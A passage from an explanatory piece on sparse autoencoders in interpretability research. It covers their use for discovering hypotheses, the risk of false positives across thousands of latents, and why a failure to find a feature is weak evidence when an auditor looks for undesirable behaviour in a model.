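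The argument for tolerating errors here is that a researcher can check a discovery without the SAE. If a latent leads the researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label headlines for that concept and test the claim directly. The latent may miss half of the protest headlines without affecting the test. This check is necessary because a search over 16,000 latents at a 5 percent significance level would produce about 800 false positives.

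Peng, Movva and colleagues concede that people need not be persuaded to invest in SAEs if they consider steering and other work on known concepts more important. Missing features also limit discovery. Finding a concept can be informative even if the dictionary lacks many others, but failing to find one may be very weak evidence that it is absent.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model represents some undesirable behaviour as a feature. If the SAE would reveal such a feature 60 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 4 percent. If the feature is rare and the SAE would reveal it only 5 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 9.5 percent.
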